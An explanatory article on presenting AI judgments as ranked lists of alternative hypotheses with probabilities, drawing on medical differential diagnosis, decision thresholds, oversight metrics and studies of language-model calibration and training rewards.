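# Ranked lists of alternative hypotheses as an output format for AI under human oversight

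## How can an AI present a judgment it is unsure of?

An AI system can present a judgment it is unsure of as a ranked list of alternative hypotheses, which gives several rival answers to one question, ordered from most to least likely. AI systems more often give a single answer, sometimes with a probability. The choice of format matters most when an overseer, a person who must accept, correct or reject the output, reviews it before anyone acts on it, as when a doctor reviews an AI's reading of a scan.

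An AI's mistakes are hard for overseers to notice, because a wrong answer can look as competent as a right one and overseers are often short of time. A designer can help by changing the output format, which determines how much of the AI's uncertainty the overseer sees. The output may show no uncertainty, a single number, or a full set of alternative hypotheses with a weight on each. Medicine is the natural place to start because it has worked with lists of alternatives for more than a century.

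### The differential diagnosis

Doctors use a differential diagnosis, which *Interpretable Differential Diagnosis with Dual-Inference Large Language Models* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines as a list of the conditions that could cause a patient's symptoms. The Boston physician Richard Cabot used the term in the title of a teaching book in 1902, eleven years before the book to which the historical article *Differentiating diseases* dates it. According to *The Case of Richard Cabot* (1990), in Clinical Methods, Cabot's book consisted of 43 case summaries, each ending with the questions "Diagnosis? Prognosis? Treatment?", and he insisted that students commit themselves in writing.

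The method itself appears in a later textbook, *Differential Diagnosis* (Cabot, 1922), first published in 1911. Cabot starts from the patient's main complaint, lists its common causes in order of frequency as far as the data allow, and then works through real cases until one cause remains. Doctors miss some diagnoses simply because they never considered the disease, which is the reason for writing a list. Cabot writes that correct diagnosis depends partly on "what enters the doctor's head as possible".

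Cabot weighted the causes of each symptom by drawing them as lines whose lengths showed their estimated frequency, based on about 180,000 cases from six years at Massachusetts General Hospital and on published statistics. These weights describe everyone with the symptom, and a particular patient may be far from average. Cabot also warned that any such list may be incomplete. A patient's jaundice, for example, may have a cause that no textbook yet contains. A list with probabilities covers this case with a residual, the probability that none of the listed candidates is right.

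The Association of American Medical Colleges now expects every new doctor to be able to produce a differential diagnosis. *EPA 2 Toolkit* (Green, Tewksbury and Wagner, 2017), the association's guide for medical schools, asks for a list that is neither too broad nor too narrow. The doctor should revise it as findings come in and encourage colleagues and patients to challenge it. A student who disregards new information or becomes defensive when questioned needs correction. Zhou and colleagues assembled 570 case notes from examination questions and textbooks, in which the reference differentials average 4.6 diagnoses, with about three supporting reasons for each.

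A good differential diagnosis also helps the doctor choose the next test. Cabot regarded every examination of a patient as an experiment on an idea about the case, and Green and colleagues consider a wide sweep of untailored tests typical of a learner. The most useful test is one whose result would differ between the leading candidates. A test that would come back positive for both doesn't help the doctor choose between them, however accurate it is. An AI that offers a list of candidates can also give the evidence for and against each, and name the observation that would distinguish the top two.

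### One scan in four formats

Suppose an AI examines a scan with a suspicious shadow on it. Its probabilities are 0.45 for a benign cause, 0.30 for an infection, 0.15 for cancer and 0.10 for something else. The overseer, a doctor, must decide whether to order a biopsy, the removal of a piece of tissue for examination. A needless biopsy does 1 unit of harm, on a scale that combines pain, risk and money. A biopsy that catches a cancer does 19 units of good. For simplicity, assume a biopsy helps only if the patient has cancer.

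If *p* is the probability of cancer, a biopsy brings an expected gain of 19*p* and an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/20, so a biopsy pays whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5%. The general formula is

threshold = 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*)

where *B* is the net benefit of acting when the patient has the disease and *H* is the net harm of acting when the patient does not. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit it to a 1975 article by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. The 5% figure is a standard illustration in this literature. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, use it as well, and explain it as the view that untreated disease is 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment.

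The 15% probability of cancer is three times the 5% threshold for a biopsy. The expected value of the biopsy is 0.15 × 19 − 0.85 × 1, or 2 units. Among a hundred patients with the same scan, performing a biopsy on all of them would find 15 cancers and result in 85 needless procedures, which is worthwhile given these values. Whether the overseer can see this depends on the AI's output.

The simplest output is a single answer, "benign". This is the AI's best guess, but the screen doesn't show that the AI gives it less than a 50% chance of being right. Since benign is the top answer, cancer can be at most equally likely, so the overseer can infer only that the probability of cancer is between 0 and 50%. An overseer who accepts the answer sends the patient home.

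The AI might add a step-by-step explanation of its one answer, for example that the shadow is benign because its edge is smooth and it has not grown. The overseer can then check the steps and may find a false one. However, the explanation may still not mention the possibility of cancer.

A single answer with a probability, such as "benign, 45%", is a real improvement because the overseer now knows there is a 55% chance of something else. A biopsy breaks even at a 5% chance of cancer, so a careful doctor might ask whether cancer accounts for at least 5 of those 55 percentage points. But the doctor has to think of the alternatives unaided and divide the 55 points among them, which is most of the diagnostic work. When the AI is nearly certain, this format works as well as any other. "Benign, 96%" leaves at most 4% for cancer, so no list could change the decision. A list helps in the middling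 cases, where the top answer leaves enough probability for an alternative that could change the decision.

A ranked list without numbers would read "benign, infection, cancer". This tells the overseer that cancer is possible but not how likely it is, since the third item on a list can have any probability from almost zero to one-third. The list would be the same if the probability of cancer were 1%, at which a biopsy loses 0.8 units on average. So a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever cancer is listed will order far too many, and one who learns to ignore third place will miss the case at hand. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, raise a similar objection to prediction sets, which are sets of candidate answers whose size can vary from case to case. A prediction set doesn't show which of its members are more credible, so its user has to invent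 a strategy for choosing among them.

The most complete format is a ranked list that gives a probability for each hypothesis and for the chance that none of them is right, such as "benign 45%, infection 30%, cancer 15%, none of these 10%". An overseer who orders a biopsy when the probability of cancer is above 5% would order one here.

| Format | What the overseer sees | Possible probability of cancer | Does it settle the biopsy? |
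|---|---|---|---|
| Bare single answer | Benign | 0 to 50% | No |
| Single answer with a probability | Benign, 45% | 0 to 45% | No |
| Ranked list without numbers | Benign, infection, cancer | 0 to 33% | No |
| Ranked list with probabilities and a residual | Benign 45%, infection 30%, cancer 15%, none of these 10% | 15% | Yes |

If the AI left out the 10% residual and scaled the other figures up to total 100%, the list would show 50%, 33% and 17%. The biopsy decision would stay the same, but every candidate would look more likely than it is, and an overseer who ruled out all three would face a contradiction instead of an outcome with a one-in-ten chance.

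To make the comparison itself and recommend a biopsy, the AI would have to know how bad each possible mistake would be, and that depends on the patient. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a drug that prevents repeat blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. For a patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking once the risk of another clot exceeds 5.9%. For a patient who thinks a clot is 22 times worse than a bleed, the threshold falls to 0.3%. The same applies to the scan. A frail patient for whom the ratio of benefit to harm is 4 to 1 has a threshold of 20%, and should decline the biopsy on the same probabilities. Any recommendation already assumes somebody's values, so giving the probabilities instead lets the people concerned apply their own.

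Numbers also let overseers add evidence the AI lacks, such as what a doctor learned from meeting the patient rather than from the scan. An AI's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% turn out true. Hullman and colleagues point out that a probability can be perfectly calibrated on the AI's information and still lead to a worse decision than the overseer's own evidence would. Suppose the patient has a kind of fever that is eight times as common with this infection as with any of the other causes, and the AI had no record of it. The doctor multiplies the weight of infection by eight, which makes the four weights 0.45, 2.40, 0.15 and 0.10, and divides each by their sum, 3.10. Infection rises to 77% and cancer drops to 4.8%, just under the threshold, so the biopsy should now wait. Few doctors would do this sum at the bedside, but even a rough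 version requires the alternatives and their weights, which are missing if the AI reports only "benign, 45%".

Hullman and colleagues show more generally that for an ideally rational decision maker with no private information, the full set of probabilities over the possible states is the most informative signal about those states that anyone could give. A ranked list with a residual comes close, since it lumps together only the least likely states. But this result concerns ideal reasoners. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, clinicians seldom use the threshold model at the bedside, and physicians often act well above or below the threshold it prescribes. The arithmetic therefore shows what each format makes possible, but experiments are needed to find out whether people take advantage of it.

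The calculation also depends on accurate probabilities. If cancer turned up in only 3% of the cases to which the AI gave 15%, the numbered list would lead to a needless biopsy, and the numbers would make that decision look rigorous. In the scan example, the AI could overstate the probability of cancer up to threefold before the decision changed, but other decisions will be closer to their thresholds, so smaller errors could change them.

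### What a list does for checking

So far the overseer has acted on the AI's probabilities. Often an overseer can do better by ordering a test, looking up a record or running a program to find out which answer is true. The overseer can then use the list to plan what to check.

Suppose the overseer of the scan can check candidates one at a time, and each check reliably shows whether that candidate is the truth. The overseer finds the truth with probability 0.45 with one check, 0.75 with two, and 0.90 with three. With a limit of three, the average is 1.8 checks per case, because the search stops at the first success and so needs a second check in only 55% of cases and a third in 25%. Over many cases, these success rates are called top-1 accuracy, which is how often the right answer comes first on the list, and top-*k* accuracy, which is how often it is among the first *k* items. The list's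 coverage is the share of cases in which it includes the right answer.

With a single answer, the overseer can make only the first of those checks. If it fails, the overseer knows that the AI was wrong but has no lead to follow. The AI's top answer is wrong in 55 of every 100 such scans, and in 45 of those 55 the right answer is further down the list. Those 45 scans are a large part of the appeal of lists, but they are an upper limit on how many errors the list can help correct, because an overseer who has no evidence to tell infection from cancer gains nothing from seeing both listed.

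The most probable hypothesis is not always the best one to check first. The overseer may sensibly test for cancer first although it ranks third, because a delay there would do more harm. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) works out when a test is worth its risks, using two thresholds where the earlier analysis had one. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower, "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper, "test-treatment" threshold. Between the two, the doctor should test and let the result decide the treatment. Cancer at 15% would fall in this middle band for most patients, too likely to dismiss and far too unlikely to justify starting cancer treatment. A test is therefore worth doing only if some possible result would change what the doctor does. If a blood test could at best lower the probability of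 cancer from 15% to 8%, a biopsy would be worthwhile either way, so the overseer can skip the blood test for this question.

Not everyone uses a list as a search plan. Hullman and colleagues describe an earlier image-labelling study of prediction sets in which some participants settled on their own answer first, then checked whether the set contained it. Others let the set limit which answers they considered. An overseer who answers first keeps an independent opinion. Letting the list limit the options saves effort, but it steers the overseer away from the right answer in the ten scans out of a hundred where the truth is "something else".

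### What to measure

Studies that compare formats report several outcomes, and treating them as one causes much confusion. Final accuracy is the share of cases in which the overseer's final decision is right. Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and researchers usually express it as a share of the cases in which the AI erred. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Time is how long the overseer takes.

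Over-reliance describes behaviour that can have several causes. The best known is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgment or other evidence. A doctor shows automation bias if they would have spotted a cancer alone but drop the suspicion after reading the AI's answer, "benign". A doctor who would have called it benign anyway also accepts the wrong advice, but the advice didn't change their judgment. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know what the overseer thought before seeing the advice, or what similar overseers conclude without it.

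Over-reliance and under-reliance mean little unless they are considered together, because a useless overseer can avoid either one. An overseer who rejects everything never over-relies on the AI, and one who accepts everything never under-relies on it but adds nothing, since the AI could have acted alone with the same results.

Final accuracy mixes the two. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *u* the share of its right answers that the overseer rejects, and *c* the share of its errors that the overseer replaces with the right answer. Then

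final accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100. With format A, overseers wrongly reject 16 of the 80 right answers and correct 10 of the 20 errors, so 74 cases end up right. With format B, they reject only 2 of the right answers and correct only 4 of the errors, so 82 end up right. Format B is eight points more accurate, but it leaves 16 of the AI's errors uncorrected, compared with 10 under format A. If the overseer's purpose is to catch the AI's mistakes, format B is worse, though a study that reported only accuracy would make it look better.

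Final accuracy can also rise without any help from the overseer. Asking for a different format may change the AI's own answers, for instance if writing out its reasoning helps it get more cases right. If the AI's accuracy, *a*, rises from 80% to 90% and the overseers accept every answer, final accuracy rises by ten percentage points even though they catch no errors. A fair comparison of formats therefore either holds the AI's answers fixed or reports results separately for the cases where the AI was wrong.

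Ranked lists also make it harder to decide what counts as wrong advice. If a patient has an infection and the AI lists infection second, a doctor who picks it has rejected the AI's first choice but still followed its list. One researcher may score this as catching an error, and another as making good use of good advice. Scoring is clearest when the correct diagnosis is not on the list, because any choice from the list is then over-reliance. When it is on the list, researchers have to state whether they are judging the top item or the whole list. They should also measure noticing an error separately from correcting it. If a patient has cancer, a doctor who rejects the AI's answer of "benign" but settles on infection has noticed the AI's error and still made a wrong diagnosis.

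Hullman and colleagues identify two faults in final accuracy, even as a measure of good decisions. The first is that it depends partly on luck. If a patient's skin looks most like melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, a doctor who acts on that is reasoning well, even if the condition turns out to be psoriasis. The second is that it counts all errors alike. Assel and colleagues show how much this can matter by comparing two tests for a disease that 20% of patients have and that is deadly if missed but easy to treat. Per thousand patients, the cautious test finds 190 of the 200 sick people and wrongly flags 400 healthy ones, while the strict test finds 100 and wrongly flags 40. The strict test is right 86% of the time and the cautious one 59%. But if a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cautious test is much better, with a net benefit equal to finding 169 sick patients per thousand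 with no false alarms, against 98 for the strict test. Similarly, an overseer who orders a biopsy for every scan like the one above will decide correctly each time but look inaccurate, because 85 in a hundred of the biopsies will be needless.

Zhou and colleagues point out that a differential also takes extra time and effort from clinicians who already have too much to do. An AI can write the list in seconds, but a person still has to read and check it, and 1.8 checks per case is nearly twice the work of one. An overseer with a long queue may read only the first line and so treat the list as a single answer.

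## Can the probabilities a language model states be trusted?

In the scan example, the AI could overstate the chance of cancer up to threefold without changing the biopsy decision. Researchers have measured how inaccurate real systems' probabilities are, mostly with language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probabilities that recent models state are informative but usually too high, and the excess tends to be largest on hard questions, where an overseer most needs help.

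### Scoring a stated probability

A single answer is either right or wrong, so checking a claim of 70% requires a batch of similar claims. Suppose an AI answers ten questions. It gives five answers a probability of 90%, and four of them are right. It gives the other five a probability of 60%, and two of them are right.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

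Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. An answer stated at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. An answer stated at 60% adds 0.16 if right and 0.36 if wrong. The ten answers add up to 2.25, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.225.

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the answers into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Here the 90% bin was right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.10, and the 60% bin was right 40% of the time, a gap of 0.20. The ECE is 0.15. The result depends partly on where one draws the bins, so *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by Brier score instead.

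Now suppose a second AI gives the same ten answers and puts 60% on every one. Six of the ten are right, so its ECE is zero and it is perfectly calibrated. But its probabilities don't help an overseer with time to check only five answers decide which five to check. The first AI has a worse ECE, but an overseer who checks its 60% group will find three of the four errors. The first AI's Brier score is only slightly better, at 0.225 against 0.24. A measure called AUROC shows the difference more clearly. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The second AI gets 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and the first gets 0.71.

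Bad calibration is also easier to repair than bad ranking. Somebody with enough past cases could notice that this AI's answers are right 80% of the time when it states 90%, and 40% of the time when it states 60%, and relabel them. That would bring the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.20 without changing any answers. Hullman and colleagues describe procedures that learn such corrections from held-out cases, as well as conformal prediction, which instead aims for a chosen average coverage. Corrections that hold within every subgroup of cases need impractical amounts of data once there are more than a few possible answers. Relabelling also can't make a constant guess more informative, because every case would still get the same probability.

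### Getting a number out of a model

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in option B. Free text is harder because the probability of a single answer is split between different wordings, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". A common workaround is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "true". Companies often withhold token probabilities for their commercial models, so outsiders cannot always use either method.

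Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask the same question ten times and count how often the same answer comes back. This takes ten runs instead of one, and it measures repeatability, so a model with a fixed misconception will look confident. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the methods on 50 graduate-level science questions with the small model GPT-4.1 mini. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement between samples, 0.21 for a stated number and 0.19 for the true-or-false method. With only 50 questions, these differences are too small to mean much. On competition mathematics, where the model was nearly always wrong, it stated a readable confidence for only 3 of 50 problems, and those averaged 92%.

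The simplest method is to ask the model to state a probability, which works with any model. Early results conflicted. According to Kim and Kang (2026) in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated probabilities were better calibrated than the probabilities with which the model generated its answers, while Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that agreement between sampled answers performed better than stated probabilities. One of Tian and colleagues' prompts asked for several guesses with a probability for each, which is close to a ranked list.

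Kim and Kang found that token probabilities can look better or worse than stated confidence depending on the text that precedes the answer when the probability is read. They kept each answer fixed and changed only that text, which some papers don't report. Across five open models, token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.57 after a bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence scored 0.70 in both comparisons. When Kim and Kang supplied answers from elsewhere, the models' stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

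Calibration also depends on the language. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four ways of measuring confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were best calibrated, followed by agreement between samples, confidence in words and, last, stated numbers. Every method was best calibrated in English. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of African languages, found an ECE of 0.561 for stated numbers and 0.429 for token probabilities, though the two were about equal in English. An overseer who works in a less common language therefore gets less reliable numbers from the same system.

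Much of the miscalibration arises when developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this step on a broad multiple-choice exam. The ECE of their token probabilities ranged from 0.04 to 0.10 before the step and from 0.11 to 0.42 after it, in the usual chat format, even though the models answered more questions correctly.

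The same study found that the models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the identical answer appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 18 percentage points for confidence stated as a number and 27 points for confidence expressed in words. This suggests that, as a precaution, an overseer can paste the AI's answer into a new conversation as their own suggestion and ask how likely it is to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that calibration improved with this framing but did not fully recover.

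### Recent measurements

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from several companies, following a plan they had registered in advance. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for every option. Across all tests, they averaged 88% confidence in their favoured answer and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and most were underconfident on easy science questions. People show the same pattern, which arises whenever confidence responds to difficulty but not by enough.

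Michael and colleagues designed a test that varied only in difficulty. They asked the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. Official life tables supply the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. The models overstated the probability more than threefold, which is enough to reverse the biopsy decision. Models trained to reason at length before answering were much better calibrated over the whole test, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

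On one test, the best models' stated probabilities scored about as well as one person's. *ConfidenceBench* consists of 200 unpublished four-option questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in a particular place, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Lower scores are better, and a guesser who always says 25% scores 0.1875. The best two of the 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, and one human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was among the newest. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards a model for getting more questions right, so the score alone can't show which model is best calibrated.

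Models from different companies can have similar accuracy but state very different probabilities. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents and ran each three times. With only the relevant documents in the folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% for all 123 of its answers, with an average of 98.5%, but was right 82.9% of the time. Its probabilities were nearly constant and poorly calibrated. Anthropic's Fable 5 varied its probabilities more and was right 94.8% of the time when it stated 90% or more. The test is small, and its automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, so the true gap between GPT-5.6-sol's stated probabilities and its accuracy is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Sánchez found that confident errors remained common under every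 scoring method he tried.

The most extreme case of overconfidence comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and then had it try to settle them. Its probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, but it solved 9. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every conjecture a 50% chance, and far worse than the 0.093 it would have scored by giving every conjecture the true success rate.

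Part of that gap comes from the study design. Selecting problems with high estimates favors overestimates, and predicting whether one will solve a problem differs from judging a finished answer. Even so, the ranking was useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician using the estimates to decide what to try first would therefore have been about three times as likely to pick a solvable problem from the top group as from the rest. An overseer can also use the ranking to check low-confidence answers first, without trusting the percentages themselves.

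| Study | Models and task | Average stated probability | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 11 models, all tests | 88% | 79% |
| Michael and colleagues | 11 models, age at death within one year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Sánchez | GPT-5.6-sol, relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Sánchez | Fable 5, relevant documents only | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% |

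### Correcting an answer by its rivals

Asking about alternative claims can expose a model's overconfidence. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the example of a model that has no information about a person named Kang Ji-hwan. The model may assign 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. He can't have been born in both years, so the total of 120% shows that the model tends to accept whatever claim it is shown.

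Their method, DINCO, has the model generate rival answers, asks for its confidence in each one separately, and divides:

corrected confidence = confidence in the answer / total confidence in all the answers

In the example, 1980 drops from 60% to 50%, and it drops further if other years also get high probabilities. A second, smaller model reduces the weight of rivals that repeat one another or don't contradict the main answer. If the total is below 100%, the method keeps the original number, because the correct answer may be missing from the list. DINCO then averages the result with a measure of how much repeated samples agree.

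On hard factual questions, Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured an ECE of 0.547 for GPT-4.1 with the true-or-false method alone and 0.089 with DINCO. Asking for several guesses with probabilities in one reply, as Tian and colleagues had done, gave GPT-4.1 an ECE of 0.338. It gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an ECE of 0.535, which was worse than asking about the single answer. A version of DINCO that needs no token probabilities reached an ECE of 0.161 with GPT-4.1, but its AUROC was only 0.605, so it corrected the size of the probabilities much more than their order.

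The separate conversations are essential because a model that writes all its candidates in one reply can adjust the percentages to add up to 100, which hides the inconsistency. A total of 100 on a ranked list is therefore no evidence that the probabilities are right. An overseer who doubts such a list can ask about each candidate in a fresh conversation and check whether the percentages still add up to 100.

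### Rewarding honest numbers

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The usual reward for questions with a known answer is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Under this reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average and "I don't know" gets 0, so training favors a guess however unlikely it is to be right. The reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it creates no incentive to state 10% rather than 99%.

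A Brier penalty supplies one. Let *p* be the true chance that an answer is right and *q* the probability the model states. The average penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, so the penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best average score. Some reasonable-looking rules are improper. If the penalty were the plain distance between *q* and the outcome, a model with a 70% chance of being right would get an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%.

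The Brier penalty can't be the whole reward, however. A model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0%, and pay no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine the penalty with the usual reward for being right, in a method they call RLCR. With *y* as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

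Subtracting the average penalty from *p* gives an average reward of *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The model maximizes this reward for a given answer by stating the answer's true probability, which leaves *p*², so the best answer to give is the one with the highest *p*. In the scan example, "benign, 45%" gives an average reward of 0.2025 and "infection, 30%" gives 0.09. "Benign, 90%" gives zero, because the exaggeration subtracts (0.90 − 0.45)², which is also 0.2025.

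This doesn't work with the logarithmic score, which is proper but has no upper limit on its penalty for a confident error. Added to the reward for correctness, it would give an answer honestly marked 50% an average of −0.19, while a nonsense answer marked 0% would earn zero. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works for bounded proper rules, if the reward for correctness is large enough relative to the penalty.

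The RLCR study trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs so that many answers were uncertain. With ordinary training, the model reached 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37. Its ECE and Brier score both equalled its error rate, as they would if the model claimed near-certainty every time. With RLCR, the model reached 62.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.03. On mathematics, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy.

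These gains are mostly in calibration. RLCR's Brier score on the first task was 0.21, and always stating its average accuracy as its confidence would have scored about 0.235. Its AUROC was 0.69, so its stated confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones only moderately well. On six other sets of questions, its ECE was 0.21, much better than the 0.46 after ordinary training but still far too high for an overseer to take the stated probabilities literally. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

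Prompting helped much less than the new reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a probability, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the reward to several answers at once.

### What people take the numbers to mean

A calibrated probability helps only if the overseer interprets it as intended, and most AI answers don't include one. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied what people infer from wording alone. Its 301 participants saw questions with explanations written by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities, which participants did not see.

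Participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and the models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than participants did. Both problems shrank when the explanations opened with wording that matched the model's confidence, such as a statement that it was unsure. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The study deliberately included many low-confidence questions, so people may overestimate less in ordinary use. The models are now old, but the finding about length applies directly to step-by-step explanations, which can raise an overseer's trust simply by being long.

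Words that express uncertainty are imprecise. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared the probabilities that language models attach to phrases such as "likely" with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the phrases in much the same order as people do but gave them higher probabilities. When a model writes "likely", readers may therefore infer a lower probability than the model attaches to the word. Terranova and colleagues add that people's readings of such phrases vary between languages.

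People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between meanings within one interview. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. In the same researchers' experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and percentages had small effects on how accurate an answer seemed, and these effects vanished once participants learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured impressions, so it can't show whether the percentages helped anyone catch an error.

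Showing people an AI's uncertainty can lead them to check its answers less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested displays that marked uncertainty at different levels of detail. Marking individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often, apparently without making them better at spotting its errors. When the display marked the uncertainty of relations within the answer, people clicked fewer links and ran fewer searches, and they reported relying more on the AI, including its account of its own uncertainty. An overseer who relies on that account instead of checking loses the independent evidence that could expose a badly calibrated probability.

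## Can language models produce good ranked lists?

Even when a model reports its probabilities honestly, they are of little use if its list omits the right answer. Most language models tested include the right answer in a short list more often than they give it as a single answer. They are much worse at reproducing the whole set of alternatives a doctor would consider, and some models trained to write lists learn to pad them.

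### Why training for one answer suppresses the others

The usual training reward, one point for a right answer, affects which answers a model gives as well as how confident it sounds. Suppose a model sees many scans like the earlier one, with probabilities of 0.45 for benign, 0.30 for infection and 0.15 for cancer. If it always answers "benign", it earns an average of 0.45 points per scan. If it varies its answers in proportion to their probabilities, it earns 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.15², or about 0.32. Training therefore pushes the model to answer "benign" every time, although infection or cancer is the correct diagnosis in 45% of these scans. RLCR, the reward for honest confidence, has the same effect on the choice of answer, because the most likely answer still earns the most.

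Asking a model the same question again doesn't reliably produce the alternatives it left out. Puri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give one diagnosis, then collected 30 answers for each patient. On average, those 30 answers contained only about four different diagnoses. They trained a second copy to give three diagnoses per reply. Ten of its replies, which also made 30 answers, contained about eight different diagnoses, including more correct ones.

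### Scoring the order of a list

Coverage counts a list as a success if the right answer appears anywhere in it, so a list with the right answer first counts the same as one with it tenth. Mean reciprocal rank gives more credit for higher positions. Each list scores 1/*r*, where *r* is the position of the right answer, or 0 if the right answer is missing, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average score over all cases. Suppose an AI ranks the right answer first, second and fourth in three cases and omits it in another. The scores are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so the mean reciprocal rank is about 0.44. Mean reciprocal rank always lies between top-1 accuracy, here 25%, and coverage, here 75%.

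For the scan list, the expected score is 0.45 + 0.30/2 + 0.15/3, or 0.65. Swapping infection and cancer would lower it to 0.625, so the expected score is higher when likelier answers come first. But nothing below the right answer affects the score, so a list of 700 items can score as well as a list of three. A list that omits the right answer also gets the same score whether that answer is cancer or something less serious.

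### Asking for a list

The simplest way to get a ranked list is to ask for one. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) tested this with 15 models on four sets of medical exam questions. They rewrote multiple-choice questions as open ones and asked the models for either one answer or all possible answers in order of likelihood. Another language model judged whether the answers matched the official key, allowing for different wording.

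Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 49.2% of questions right when it gave one answer. When it gave a ranked list, the list averaged 3.4 items and included the right answer 68.5% of the time. Thirteen of the 15 models did better with a list, which is unsurprising because a list has more chances to be right. The order of the answers is better evidence of skill. When Gemini's list included the right answer, that answer's average position was 1.4. Gemini's mean reciprocal rank across all questions, including those where the list missed the right answer, was 58.9%.

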